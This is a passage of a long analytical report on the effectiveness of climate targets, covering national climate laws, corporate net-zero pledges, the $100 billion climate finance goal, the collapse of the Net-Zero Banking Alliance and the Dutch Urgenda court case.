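In *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation*, Eskander and Fankhauser (2020) studied climate laws in 133 countries between 1999 and 2016. They estimated that each new law lowered carbon intensity by 0.78% a year over its first three years and by 1.79% after that. They attributed a total reduction of 38 billion tonnes to these laws, about as much as the world emits in a year. The effect came mainly from acts of parliament rather than executive orders, and from countries with a strong rule of law.

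This supports the idea that legal form matters. But a count of laws treats a framework like the Climate Change Act and a subsidy for wind farms as one law each, so it can't separate the effect of targets from that of instruments. If the effects added up, ten laws would lower carbon intensity by about 18%, but the tenth law probably does less than the first. Governments may also pass more laws when they expect emissions to fall anyway, a selection problem that also affects studies of treaties.

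In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser and colleagues (2024) looked for sudden falls in emissions, relative to other countries, and then checked which policies had started around the same time. They covered the buildings, electricity, industry and transport sectors of 41 countries between 1998 and 2022. From a catalogue of about 1,500 policies, they found 63 cases of large reductions, which together cut emissions by between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Most involved a combination of policies. Bans and subsidies rarely preceded a large fall on their own but often did so alongside a tax or another price incentive. The method misses policies that work gradually and can't prove that a policy caused a fall, but the finding counts against relying on announcements alone.

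From 2013 the UK charged power companies a carbon tax on top of the EU permit price, while EU air pollution rules were closing old coal plants and subsidies were paying for wind farms. *Carbon pricing and power sector decarbonization* (Leroutier, 2022) used a synthetic control to estimate that UK power-sector emissions between 2013 and 2017 were on average about a quarter lower than they would otherwise have been, and attributed most of this to the tax.

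The same carbon budgets covered homes, where ministers relied on weaker policies. Fewer than 2% of British homes have a heat pump, which the Climate Change Committee says is among the lowest shares in Europe. Installations in existing homes grew by 56% in 2024 but only 7% in 2025, although the national target did not change between those two years. The Committee attributes the slowdown to fewer installations under an energy-company scheme that had paid for about a third of them. The government has since closed the scheme. Power stations are, however, easier to deal with than homes, because a few dozen companies own them and the work does not require access to people's homes.

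So it is the policy instrument that directly cuts emissions. The target can help bring the instrument about, but it is hard to show that it did. Britain's carbon tax on electricity, for example, also raised money for the Treasury, which may have wanted it even without a carbon budget. The link is clearest in road transport, where ministers used powers in the Climate Change Act to introduce a mandate requiring carmakers to sell a rising share of zero-emission cars and vans from 2024. Nearly one in four new cars sold in 2025 was electric. Carmakers have pressed for easier terms, and the government has already weakened some of the incentives. It is reviewing the mandate in 2026, and the Committee warns that further concessions would severely damage the country's chances of meeting its 2030 pledge.

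## Company net-zero targets

Companies have to pay carbon prices and meet sales mandates, but many have also set their own climate targets, usually without any law requiring it. More than half of the companies in the Forbes 2000, a ranking of the world's largest publicly traded companies, have pledged to reach net zero, according to the NewClimate Institute, a German climate research group. A company normally pays no fine for missing its target, and it can change the target at any time.

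### What a company promises

Companies typically pledge to reach net zero by a specific year, most often 2050. The NewClimate Institute says these pledges have become less vague, with more companies now promising to cut emissions by at least 90% from a base year. It also says that companies' actions still don't match their promises.

How much a pledge covers depends on which emissions the company counts. Companies sort them into three "scopes":

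- Scope 1 is what comes directly from things the company owns or controls, such as its furnaces and trucks.
- Scope 2 is what power stations and other suppliers emit to produce the energy it buys.
- Scope 3 is everything else in its value chain, from its suppliers' factories to its customers' use of its products.

Most of an oil company's emissions are in scope 3, because they come from customers burning the fuel. The company could reach net zero in scopes 1 and 2 and still sell as much oil as before.

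The scopes overlap, so adding up companies' emissions, or their promised cuts, counts many tonnes several times. When a power station burns coal to run a factory that makes car parts, the same tonne of carbon dioxide is scope 1 for the power company, scope 2 for the factory and scope 3 for the carmaker. Dufour, Möllersten and colleagues (2025), in *Corporate net-zero*, find that if every company set and met a net-zero target under the usual "science-based" rules, companies would have to remove several times more carbon dioxide than the world was still emitting.

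Companies can also calculate scope 2 emissions in two ways. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based method uses the electricity the company has contracted for, including any renewable energy certificates it buys. Between 2021 and 2025, median scope 2 emissions among the large American companies in the S&P 500 fell by about 39% by the location-based method and 59% by the market-based method, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Emission Impossible*. Buying a certificate from an existing wind farm can lower the market-based figure without changing what any power station burns. Even the location-based figure falls when the grid gets cleaner, which may have nothing to do with the company. Scope 3 gets much less attention. Of these companies, 82% disclose at least some of their scope 3 emissions, but only 33% have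 a target for reducing them.

### Emissions after the pledge

*Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) covers 1,972 large companies, mainly in high-emitting industries. The number with a net-zero target rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024, or 63% of the total.

Between 2019 and 2023, emissions in the main dataset fell by about 7% on average, and emissions per dollar of revenue fell by about 25%. These averages include companies that never made a pledge, so a fall of that size doesn't show that a company's target worked. Emissions per dollar are also a poor guide to progress, because a company can lower them just by raising its prices.

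Selection is as much of a problem for companies as for countries. Dietz and Hastreiter scored companies on how well they managed climate issues, giving more weight to demanding practices. The average score in 2019 was 1.2. Within an industry, a company that scored one point higher was about 6.5 percentage points more likely to announce a net-zero target the following year.

To make the comparison fairer, the researchers paired each year's adopters with companies that had not yet adopted a target but had similar emissions, market value, management scores, regions and industries. Management scores averaged 1.8 for adopters and 1.2 for the other companies before pairing, and about 1.7 for both groups afterwards. The researchers then ran a staggered difference-in-differences analysis, comparing each year's adopters only with companies that had not yet adopted a target.

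They ran the comparison on two sets of emissions data:

| | Trucost | Transition Pathway Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | about 1,600 | about 200 |
| Years | 2015–2023 | 2015–2022 |
| Emissions covered | Scopes 1 and 2, and suppliers' emissions | Whichever scopes matter most in the industry |
| Measure | Total, and per unit of revenue | Per unit of physical output, such as a tonne of steel |
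| Comparison group | Matched | Unmatched, because the sample is too small |

In the Trucost data, adopters and matched companies had similar emissions trends before the pledge. Afterwards, the adopters' emissions were generally lower, especially after two or three years. But the 95% confidence interval includes zero in every year, so the data are consistent with either a modest cut or no effect. The estimated fall is larger in the smaller dataset, but it is also imprecise, and without matching it may only reflect which companies made pledges. Companies whose targets included scope 3 did not cut emissions significantly more than those whose targets excluded it.

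The results for particular years of adoption are less stable. In a January 2026 draft, Dietz and Hastreiter reported statistically significant cuts in the Trucost data among companies that had pledged in 2020. The draft counted 34 targets in 2019 and 1,276 in 2024, and they suggested that early adopters might have been more committed or might have had more time. In the April revision, those cuts were no longer significant. The only significant cuts were in the smaller dataset, among companies that had pledged in 2021 and 2022, which is the opposite of what either explanation predicts. With so many groups and measures, some of these results are probably due to chance.

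The short period is also a reason not to treat the result as proof of failure. Most companies made their pledges in 2020 or later, and a steelmaker is unlikely to replace its furnaces within three years of making one. But warming depends on cumulative emissions, so a company that waits until the 2040s to cut its emissions will cause more warming than one that starts now, even if it meets its target on time.

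### Better management, partly before the pledge

Plans and procedures can change faster than factories, so Dietz and Hastreiter also looked at 13 management practices in about 1,400 companies. Adopters did no better than matched companies after their pledge on a simple count of practices, and they did significantly worse after three years on a measure that ranks companies on five levels.

Many companies that made pledges already followed the basic practices, such as publishing a climate policy, reporting scope 1 and 2 emissions and making a board member responsible for climate. Companies without a pledge were catching up on these, so the difference between the two groups shrank. The smaller difference probably doesn't mean that pledges made companies worse managed.

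The result is the opposite on the score that gives more weight to rarer practices, where adopters improved significantly more than the matched companies, mainly in strategic planning. This score counts a practice that a tenth of companies follow more than three times as much as one that half of them follow. The demanding practices include working out how the business would fare under different climate scenarios and setting an internal carbon price, a notional charge that managers add when they compare investments.

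The improvement began the year before the pledge, at least among companies that announced one in 2021. They may have been preparing for the announcement, in which case the coming target may have caused some of the change. Or they may have already decided to take climate change more seriously, and that decision led to both the planning and the pledge. The comparison can't separate these possibilities, because matching companies on past scores doesn't show what their boards were about to decide.

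### Science-based targets

Some companies submit their targets to the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a non-profit that checks whether the promised cuts fit the Paris temperature goal. It doesn't certify how companies will achieve those cuts. A common standard should make it harder to choose a convenient target, although companies still choose whether to submit one.

Sun, Jia and Oliva (2025), in *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance*, compared companies that had adopted carbon targets with matched companies, in a sample of over 700. A small group of early adopters improved after four or five years, but the effect across all adopters was not consistently significant. Most had adopted their targets in 2020 or 2021, so few had been in the programme for that long. The companies with the highest emissions for their industry did not improve. Those with the lowest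 sometimes appeared to benefit more, but only when Sun and colleagues compared the best and worst 20% or 25%, not 10%.

Earlier research on these targets, which Sun and colleagues summarise, is mixed. Freiberg and co-authors found that companies that adopted the targets then invested more in carbon projects and saved more emissions through those projects, but that these companies already had a record of setting and meeting ambitious targets. Bolton and Kacperczyk found that companies that had committed to the programme did not generally do better on scope 1 emissions. Giesekam and co-authors found that companies achieved many of the targets in the same year that the initiative approved them, so some companies, like the invented Country A, seem to have promised what they had already done.

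### Targets that came due in 2020

Nobody can yet check whether companies will meet their 2050 targets, but many older company targets ended in 2020. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) traced 1,041 companies whose targets ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of their scope 1 or scope 2 emissions. By the companies' own reports, 633 (61%) met their target and 88 (8%) missed it. The other 320 (31%) stopped mentioning theirs without disclosing the result.

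Some of the 320 companies that reported no outcome had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one for a later year, and the 320 as a group cut emissions about as much as the companies that reported success. But Jiang and colleagues could calculate the outcome for targets on total emissions, and 63% of the non-reporting companies with such targets would have missed them. If that share holds for all 320, roughly 290 of the 1,041 companies missed their target, more than three times the number that reported missing it. The pandemic should also have made it unusually easy for many of them to meet a 2020 target.

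When 2020 came, for example, Finnair's financial statements did not mention the airline's target for that year, but it had new targets to roughly halve emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Energy companies seem especially likely to drop a target in this way. About 39% of those in the sample stopped reporting on their target, while only two reported a failure.

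The failures drew little attention. Jiang and colleagues found 78 sustainability reports from the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the miss. The press covered three of the 88 failures. The researchers found no significant change in share prices, the tone of environmental news about the companies, their environmental ratings, or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. With only 88 companies, these tests could have failed to detect a small penalty, but they should have detected a large one.

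When the companies had announced their targets, their share prices hadn't moved significantly either, but news coverage had become more favourable and their environmental ratings had risen. A company could therefore gain some goodwill by setting a target and keep it after missing the target.

The press reported only three of the failures, those at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear, and all three companies had admitted them in their own reports. Kraft Heinz shares did about 6% worse than expected in the days around the article, and FedEx shares about 4% worse. This is very weak evidence, because many other things can move two companies' share prices in two weeks. But if publicity hurts, a company that has missed its target has a good reason to keep quiet about it.

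### What government targets and caps add

A government's target might influence companies even if their own targets do not. *Are Firms' and Governments' Emission Reduction Commitments Aligned?* (Goodhart, Nieto and Vu, 2026), a paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), tested this with more than 89,000 survey observations of companies in 94 countries. It found that companies did more to monitor their carbon dioxide emissions and manage their energy use in countries with a government net-zero target for 2050 or earlier than in countries with a later target or none. The effect was larger in Western Europe.

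The analysis controls for each company's characteristics and for fixed differences between countries, which makes it better than a simple comparison of green countries with others. Still, a government that adopts a net-zero target often changes its energy taxes and reporting rules around the same time, and companies may be responding to those changes. The analysis also measures company practices rather than emissions, and a factory can install meters without reducing its emissions.

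Companies with audited accounts were the most likely to adopt these practices, and small and medium-sized companies were the least likely. In Eastern European countries outside the EU, companies in energy-intensive industries were less likely to adopt them than their EU counterparts, which face the EU's carbon price and other rules. This is consistent with policy mattering more than promises, although the two groups differ in many other ways.

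A government cap can also cancel out a company's voluntary emissions cuts. Akey, Appel and colleagues (2024), in *Do carbon markets undermine private climate initiatives?*, studied companies that made climate commitments while subject to the EU Emissions Trading System. These companies handed over fewer permits after committing, which suggests that they cut emissions, and their environmental, social and governance ratings improved. But they also sold more permits to others. Because of the waterbed effect, a company can honestly report a cut that left Europe's total emissions unchanged.

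Company targets might even weaken government policy. Researchers quoted in Imperial College London's *Voluntary corporate emissions targets not enough to create real climate action* say companies have already cited their voluntary targets as a reason to delay or water down regulation. If a target helps a company avoid a rule that would have forced deeper cuts, emissions end up higher than they would have been without the target. A comparison with similar companies wouldn't detect this, because the rule would have applied to them too.

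### The oil companies' retreats

In 2020 BP promised to cut its oil and gas output by 40% by 2030, which went further than most of its rivals' promises. It could have met part of that target by selling oilfields to other companies, which would not have reduced the world's output. In February 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices, BP reduced the planned cut to 25% and said the world needed secure supplies of oil and gas. Two years later it dropped the cut and planned to increase production. Its chief executive, Murray Auchincloss, said the company had been too optimistic about the speed of the energy transition. BP's shares had also done worse than its rivals', and Elliott Management, an activist investor, had bought a stake.

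Shell had promised to lower the carbon intensity of the energy it sells by 20% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. In March 2024, while appealing against a Dutch court order to cut its emissions, it loosened the 2030 target to 15–20% and abandoned the 2035 target. It cited uncertainty about the pace of the energy transition, and expected to sell less electricity than planned. The Norwegian company Equinor halved its planned investment in renewables and low-carbon projects in February 2025, blaming higher costs and a slower transition.

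These are the companies' own explanations, and blaming the pace of the transition is easier than admitting that oil had become more profitable than wind farms. But the two explanations overlap, because wind and solar projects are more profitable when governments tax carbon and customers switch to electricity. An oil company that expects neither to happen soon will expect to earn more from drilling. Money is a common worry in other industries too. In a poll reported by the Harvard Law School Forum, 55% of executives named capital allocation, cost or return on investment as a likely reason for their organisation to adjust or delay its climate targets.

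Net Zero Climate's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) describes such rollbacks as exceptions and says the number of net-zero targets was still growing. But counting targets is a poor way to detect a retreat. Shell abandoned its 2035 target but kept its aim of net zero by 2050, so a count of net-zero pledges would show no change.

### Symbol, option or slow change

There are at least three ways to explain why so many pledges have produced so little measurable change. They predict different things:

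| Explanation | Soon after the pledge | When keeping the target gets expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic promise | No cut in emissions and no costly change in management | The company drops the target quietly, or keeps it and does nothing |
| Waiting under uncertainty | Some planning, but few large investments | The company delays, and invests later if policy gets firmer or technology cheaper |
| Slow organisational change | Better planning, perhaps before the pledge, with emissions falling some years later | The company may adjust the target but continues to cut |

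The vanished targets of 2020 fit the first explanation best, as does a study of the language of net-zero pledges described in the University of Birmingham's *Net zero pledges*. The study concludes that companies often use net zero to maintain their legitimacy, though the wording of a pledge can't show whether a company has cut its emissions. But if every pledge were symbolic, the companies making them would have no reason to take up difficult planning practices that few outsiders read about.

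Waiting can be reasonable for a company that doesn't know whether governments will keep their own promises. Economists compare it to holding an option, because the company can convert its plants later and gives up little by delaying. The oil companies' retreats fit this explanation, since the companies scaled back as expected returns fell. If the explanation is right, companies should cut emissions more where climate policy is firm and hard to reverse. The CEPR results are consistent with this, but only for monitoring and energy management.

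Dietz and Hastreiter favour the third explanation. They found too little change to suggest that a demanding goal by itself pushes a company into early action, but enough that the pledges can't be dismissed as empty. Their management results support this explanation, and the late improvement among early adopters in Sun and colleagues' study is at least consistent with it. This explanation is also the hardest to test so far, because it predicts small effects now and larger ones in later years, for which there are no data yet.

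Even if the third explanation is correct, the pledge may have caused little of the change. A board that has already decided to close its coal plants may announce a net-zero target because of that decision, and would have closed them without the target. The announcement could still help later, for example if a new chief executive who wants to reverse the plan has to explain why. BP's new chief executive had to give such an explanation in 2025 but still reversed the plan.

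## Finance targets: the $100 billion goal and the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

BP and Shell scaled back their plans partly because they expected low returns from clean energy. Two other promises were about finance. In 2009 rich countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year for climate action, and in 2021 a group of banks promised to align their lending with net zero. The first promise should be easy to check because it specified an amount and a date.

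### Two years late

Developed countries made the promise at the Copenhagen summit, with 2020 as the deadline, and later extended it to 2025. They promised to "mobilise" the money, which is looser than promising to give it. The OECD has tracked the goal since 2015 at the donors' request. The method in the OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2024* counts:

- grants, loans and investments that governments provide directly
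- the developed countries' share of what development banks and climate funds provide
- export credits, mostly for renewable energy
- private investment that this public money brings in

The second item needs a formula because developing countries also own part of the World Bank and similar banks. These banks provided $71.3 billion in climate finance in 2024, and the OECD credited developed countries with $50.5 billion of it.

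| Year | Total by the OECD's count |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $83.3 billion |
| 2021 | $89.6 billion |
| 2022 | $115.9 billion |
| 2023 | $132.8 billion |
| 2024 | $136.7 billion |

Developed countries met the $100 billion goal in 2022, two years late. That year's increase was the largest on record and took the total to a level not expected before 2025, according to the OECD's *Developed countries materially surpassed their USD 100 billion climate finance commitment* (2024).

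The small rise in 2024 came entirely from private money, which grew by a third to $30.5 billion. Public finance fell by 2.6% to $101.6 billion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026).

The OECD won't have figures for 2025, the goal's last year, before 2027. The 2025 figures matter most for judging whether the promise constrained donors, because donors cut their aid budgets that year. Development aid, which supplies most public climate finance, fell by 23.1% in 2025, according to a report by Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation described in News.at's *UNO-Klimakonferenz mit Klimafinanzierung als "Dauerbrenner"*. The foundation expects a further fall of 6.9%.

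### How much of a loan is a gift

The OECD's total counts loans at face value. Suppose a government lends $100 million for ten years at 2% interest when the market rate is 5%. At the market rate, the interest and final repayment are worth about $77 million today, so the government has in effect given away $23 million. The total still includes the full $100 million, the same amount as for a loan at the market rate, which gives nothing away.

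This matters because loans made up 67% of public climate finance in 2024, and grants only 29%. About three-quarters of the loans that governments made directly were on better terms than the market offered, Argus Media reports. Development banks and other multilateral bodies provided 90% of their climate finance as loans, and only about a quarter of those loans were on better-than-market terms, according to Eurodad's *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans*.

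Oxfam's *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update* (Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues, 2026) uses official project data to estimate how much money donors gave up. The researchers counted 85–100% of the value of projects that donors labelled as mainly about climate, and usually 30–50% where climate was a secondary purpose. They then replaced each loan with the part that amounts to a gift. This left $32.5–44.5 billion for 2024, at most a third of the official total. Most of the reduction comes from the treatment of loans.

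The gap is partly because the official total includes private investment, while Oxfam's estimate covers what developed countries provided themselves or through multilateral bodies. Oxfam's estimate is 32–44% of the $101.6 billion of public finance.

The result also depends on the interest rate used for comparison. Raising it from 5% to 7% would increase the gift in the example above from $23 million to $35 million. Oxfam argues that the OECD's standard method for valuing loans uses rates that are too high, although rising market rates have narrowed the difference. For loans made directly by governments in 2024, Oxfam's figure is 82% of the OECD method's, so this dispute matters much less than whether to count the whole loan.

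A better objection to Oxfam's figure is that a loan can help the borrower even when it costs the lender nothing. A development bank can borrow cheaply and pass on the savings to a country that commercial banks would charge far more. Oxfam's figure is the right way to judge whether the promise cost donors anything, but it doesn't measure how many solar farms or sea walls the money paid for.

Kowalzig and colleagues accept that the official figures are correct under the rules donors agreed on. Developed countries met the goal as they had written it, but gave up far less than $100 billion.

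Counting loans at face value also lets a government under pressure cut the cost of its climate finance without lowering its reported total. In July 2026 Britain said it would switch some of its climate finance from grants to loans and use the savings to help pay for a cap on bus fares, according to *Urgent climate finance pleas at COP31 face a non-urgent response* (2026). Replacing a grant with a loan of the same size would leave Britain's reported contribution unchanged.

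### New money or old aid

Even a grant may not increase total aid if the donor takes it from another part of the aid budget. If a government with $10 billion for aid moves $2 billion from schools to flood defences, climate finance rises by $2 billion and total aid stays the same. If it relabels an irrigation project it was already funding as a climate project, reported climate finance rises but spending doesn't change. Oxfam and CARE object to donors diverting aid from core development work to climate goals in their *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025* (2025).

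Neither the OECD's total nor Oxfam's estimate shows how much climate finance developed countries would have provided without the goal. Governments may have increased funding from $83.3 billion to $136.7 billion because they were embarrassed about missing the deadline. But development banks were also expanding their climate lending, and donors with fixed aid budgets had an incentive to classify projects they already favored as climate finance.

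Donors could also exceed the $100 billion goal while giving less to the poorest countries. Between 2022 and 2024, total climate finance grew by almost $21 billion, while finance for low-income countries fell from $11.1 billion to $9.6 billion, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). Nearly two-thirds of the 2024 total went to cutting emissions. Adaptation, which means preparing for floods, droughts and other effects of warming, received a quarter, down from a third in 2020. Adaptation projects rarely earn enough revenue to repay a loan.

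### The $300 billion goal

At the COP29 summit in Baku in November 2024, governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". They also called on everyone, including private investors, to raise total climate finance for these countries to $1.3 trillion a year by the same date.

Reaching $300 billion from the 2024 total would take growth of about 7.4% a year. But the new rules count all climate finance through the development banks, including the share that belongs to developing countries. The OECD puts that share at $20.8 billion in 2024, and the private investment it brought in at $6.6 billion. Adding both would raise the 2024 total to about $164 billion with no new spending, and cut the growth needed to about 5.6% a year. Governments also left it unclear how much of the $300 billion developed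 countries must provide themselves, and whether voluntary payments from countries such as China will count.

The $1.3 trillion goal is much further from being met. The comparable figure in 2023 was about $196 billion, according to Schonhardt (2025), in *The Paris Agreement at 10*. An analysis by Brazil, which hosted COP30, found that the world would fall $840 billion short on current trends.

COP30, held in Belém, did not settle who would provide climate finance. Developing countries wanted talks devoted to Article 9.1 of the Paris Agreement, which obliges developed countries to provide finance. They got a two-year work programme on climate finance in general, with Article 9.1 as one part of it. The summit also called for adaptation finance to triple by 2035 but did not specify a baseline.

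Both disputes returned at COP31 in Antalya. *Parties clash over adaptation finance re* (Hong, 2026) reports that developing countries complained they could not plan around an adaptation goal without a baseline. The summit ended without a decision on a proposed $120 billion figure (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026). The draft on the work programme shrank from 11 pages with 123 sets of square brackets, which mark disputed wording, to two pages with a single pair around the entire text (Carbon Brief, *Slimmed-down climate finance text lands, with most substance gone*, 2026).

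The parties eventually adopted a decision that commits governments to two more years of discussion but not to any payment. It provides for workshops, annual reports and discussions at the next two summits, in a "non-punitive and non-prescriptive manner". Palmuu (2026), in *Climate finance work programme successfully secured over 2027-2028*, calls this a win for developing countries, because the EU, Switzerland and New Zealand had wanted no text at all. Palmuu writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, but still concedes that the decision falls far short of what those countries had asked for.

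At the summit, governments also pledged $50.2 million to the Adaptation Fund, which makes grants. That was a sixth of the fund's $300 million annual target, and the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Italy and Australia pledged nothing, according to Yeni Şafak's *COP31 pledges to Adaptation Fund reach only $50.2 million*.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

UNEP's finance initiative launched the Net-Zero Banking Alliance on 21 April 2021, with 43 founding banks. Members promised to align their financing with net zero by 2050 or sooner, consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C. Each bank had 18 months to set its first targets, for 2030 or earlier, and had to report on them every year. The worst penalty a bank faced for not complying was losing its membership.

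A bank's emissions come almost entirely from its borrowers, so a member of the alliance first had to find out how much those borrowers emitted. *Modeling Methane Intensity of Oil and Gas Upstream Activities by Production Profile* (2024) estimates how much methane different oil and gas operations release and suggests that member banks could use such estimates to measure their clients' emissions.

At its height the alliance had more than 140 members, with around 40% of the world's banking assets. But its American members soon faced political attacks. In October 2022, 19 Republican state attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest US banks about their membership. Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors about whom to do business with, so a joint decision to stop lending to oil companies might count as an illegal boycott. The alliance argued that each bank set its own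 targets and made its own lending decisions. Some states also threatened the banks' revenue. A 2021 Texas law, for example, bars companies that the state considers to be boycotting fossil fuels from many public contracts.

That same month, the umbrella group for financial net-zero alliances stopped requiring its members to follow the UN's Race to Zero campaign, which had tightened its criteria on new coal projects. American banks had worried that the stricter criteria would expose them to lawsuits. The change kept them in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance for two more years.

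The six largest US banks all left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance between Donald Trump's election in November 2024 and his inauguration in January 2025. Goldman Sachs left first, on 6 December. Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America followed by the end of the month, and Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase left in early January. Canada's largest banks began leaving later in January, and several Japanese banks left in March.

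In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen the central commitment, letting banks aim for "well below 2°C" instead of 1.5°C. Triodos, a Dutch bank that specialises in ethical lending, left because the rules had become too weak. HSBC left in July, and Barclays and UBS in August. Barclays said that, with most of the global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work. The alliance suspended its activities at the end of August, and on 3 October its members voted to close it.

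The antitrust claim had some merit. In August 2025 a federal judge in Texas allowed most of a related case to proceed, in which several states accused three large asset managers of conspiring to reduce coal production. But the legal theory had been public since 2022, and the banks had stayed in the alliance. The election in late 2024 then changed who would control the federal government, which made membership riskier. The banks gave up little by leaving because they could keep their individual targets.

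Barclays's explanation also fits the account of reciprocity by Downs and his co-authors. A bank that limits its lending to oil companies loses business to rivals that don't, so a shared pledge is worth more to each member when the others keep it. When the big American banks left, staying became less attractive even for banks that no American state had threatened. Reciprocity did not hold the alliance together because members could not penalize banks that left.

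### Whether the banks had lent differently

*Business as Usual* (2024), by Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez, uses administrative records of bank loans from 19 European countries to test how banks' climate commitments affected their lending. Large banks and those with the most lending to polluting industries were especially likely to make commitments, so simply comparing banks that made them with banks that didn't would be misleading. Loan records allow a closer comparison because many companies borrow from several banks. If a cement maker borrows less only from its lenders with a climate commitment, the commitment is a plausible cause, because a company that wanted less credit would borrow less from all its lenders.

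The committed banks reduced their lending to the industries they had targeted, but banks without commitments reduced theirs about as much. The estimates rule out an extra cut of more than 2.6% by the committed banks. These banks also did not charge polluting companies higher interest rates.

Banks often say they prefer to keep polluting clients and press them to change. The researchers found that companies were no more likely to set a climate target after their bank had made a commitment. The clients' emissions may still have fallen, but this finding makes it less likely that pressure from the banks was the cause. The banks' own environmental ratings rose after they made the commitment.

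An earlier study by Marcin Kacperczyk and José-Luis Peydró, *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel*, reached a different conclusion. It used data on syndicated loans, which groups of banks make jointly to large companies. Companies with high direct emissions received less credit and invested less after their banks made climate commitments, but their environmental performance did not clearly improve.

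The two studies may both be right. Kacperczyk and Peydró studied early commitments, made before joining became common among large banks, and early adopters may have been more serious. The European study covers far more loans, including those to smaller companies, and is better evidence about the kind of pledge that most of the alliance's members made. But it ends too early to show what banks would have done as their 2030 targets approached. If the pledges had little effect on lending, the alliance's collapse probably had little effect on it either.

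Even if some banks cut lending, emissions would not necessarily fall. A company that loses one lender may find another, unless so many banks cut lending that it can't replace the loan on similar terms.

### Where clean energy money comes from

Investment in clean energy kept growing while the banks left the alliance. In *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026), the IEA expects the world to invest $3.4 trillion in energy this year, 5% more than in 2025, with $2.2 trillion going to clean energy and about $1.2 trillion to oil, gas and coal. According to the IEA's 2025 report, fossil fuel supply received 30% more investment than electricity ten years earlier, but by 2025 electricity received about 50% more than fossil fuel supply.

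Down To Earth's *Clean energy investment saved fuel importers 260 billion in 2025* reports that "clean" investment, a broad category, includes nuclear power, efficiency and around $550 billion for electricity grids, up nearly 20% in a year. Grids also carry electricity from coal plants, and companies are expanding them partly to supply factories, air conditioning and data centres.

The finance goal can't explain much of the $2.2 trillion in clean investment. Roughly $90 billion of the $136.7 billion went to cutting emissions, equal to about 4% of clean investment. Other targets may have contributed more by leading to subsidies and mandates, but investment would have grown without those targets for several reasons.

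One of these is energy security. The IEA's *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* reports that the conflict has made fuel-importing countries more interested in domestic energy sources, including renewables, nuclear power and, in some cases, coal. Investment in natural gas will reach $330 billion in 2026, the highest in a decade. Governments pursuing their climate targets would have less reason to increase spending on coal and gas.

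Interest rates matter for a solar farm because it has no fuel bill and nearly all its cost comes at the start. Repaying $100 million over 20 years takes about $8.0 million a year at 5% interest and $11.7 million, or 46% more, at 10%. Debt financing for energy grew by 10% in 2025 as lending rates fell in major economies, and much of it went to clean power, grids and batteries, according to the IEA's *The financial choices shaping our energy futures*. Public subsidies for renewables declined that year.

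Falling equipment prices make the investment totals hard to interpret. Without the cost reductions of the past decade, the investments planned for 2026 would cost nearly twice as much, according to GreentechLead's *Global Energy Investment 2026*. Spending can therefore fall in a year when countries install more panels. China drove much of the price drop and accounts for nearly a third of clean energy investment, Energymagz reports. Its government has climate targets, but it also wants to dominate the industries that make batteries, panels and electric cars, and to import less oil. The investment totals can't show how much of the spending is due to the targets.

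Africa has a fifth of the world's people but receives 2% of clean energy investment, and its total energy investment has fallen by a third in a decade, according to the IEA's *Global energy investment set to rise to $3.3 trillion in 2025*. It has 60% of the world's best solar resources. Lily Odarno of the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, told Schonhardt that the premium investors demand in riskier economies can make clean energy projects up to five times more expensive. Cheap panels do little to offset a premium of that size, but a grant or a loan well below the market rate can offset it. Such funding is therefore more likely in these economies than elsewhere to pay for projects that nobody would otherwise have built. Yet low-income countries received only 7% of the climate finance that developed countries reported for 2024.

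## Climate targets in court

Donors and banks largely decided for themselves what their promises required. Governments can't always do that, because citizens can ask a judge to decide. British judges could apply the detailed duties in the Climate Change Act. Judges elsewhere have started from much vaguer duties, such as the duty to protect life, and used governments' own climate goals to work out what those duties require.

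### How a goal becomes a legal standard

A court would struggle to decide from scratch how much warming is too much, since constitutions and human rights treaties don't mention temperatures. But if a government has already endorsed a limit on warming, a judge can treat the danger as agreed and ask whether the government's conduct fits the limit. The limit does not have to be legally binding, because it is evidence of what the government knew and thought necessary.

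The hard part for courts is turning a shared global limit into a limit on one country's emissions. A judge can choose the national figure, which looks like making policy, or order the government to choose it, which lets the government pick a weak one.

### The Dutch order

In November 2012 Urgenda, a Dutch environmental group, asked its government to cut national emissions to 40% below the 1990 level by 2020. The government refused, and Urgenda sued on behalf of 886 citizens. In June 2015 the District Court of The Hague ordered a cut of at least 25%. An appeal court upheld the order in October 2018, as did the Supreme Court in December 2019, a year before the deadline.

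According to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands' *Dutch State to reduce greenhouse gas emissions by 25%* (2019), the Dutch government and its opponents agreed that emissions had to fall quickly and eventually almost to zero, but disagreed about the speed. The government relied on the EU's target of a 20% cut by 2020. The judges took their 25% figure from a 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which found that developed countries would need to cut emissions by 25–40% by 2020 to have a good chance of staying below 2°C. UN climate conferences had repeatedly endorsed that range. The government had planned a 30% cut until 2011, and it couldn't explain why a smaller one had become sufficient.

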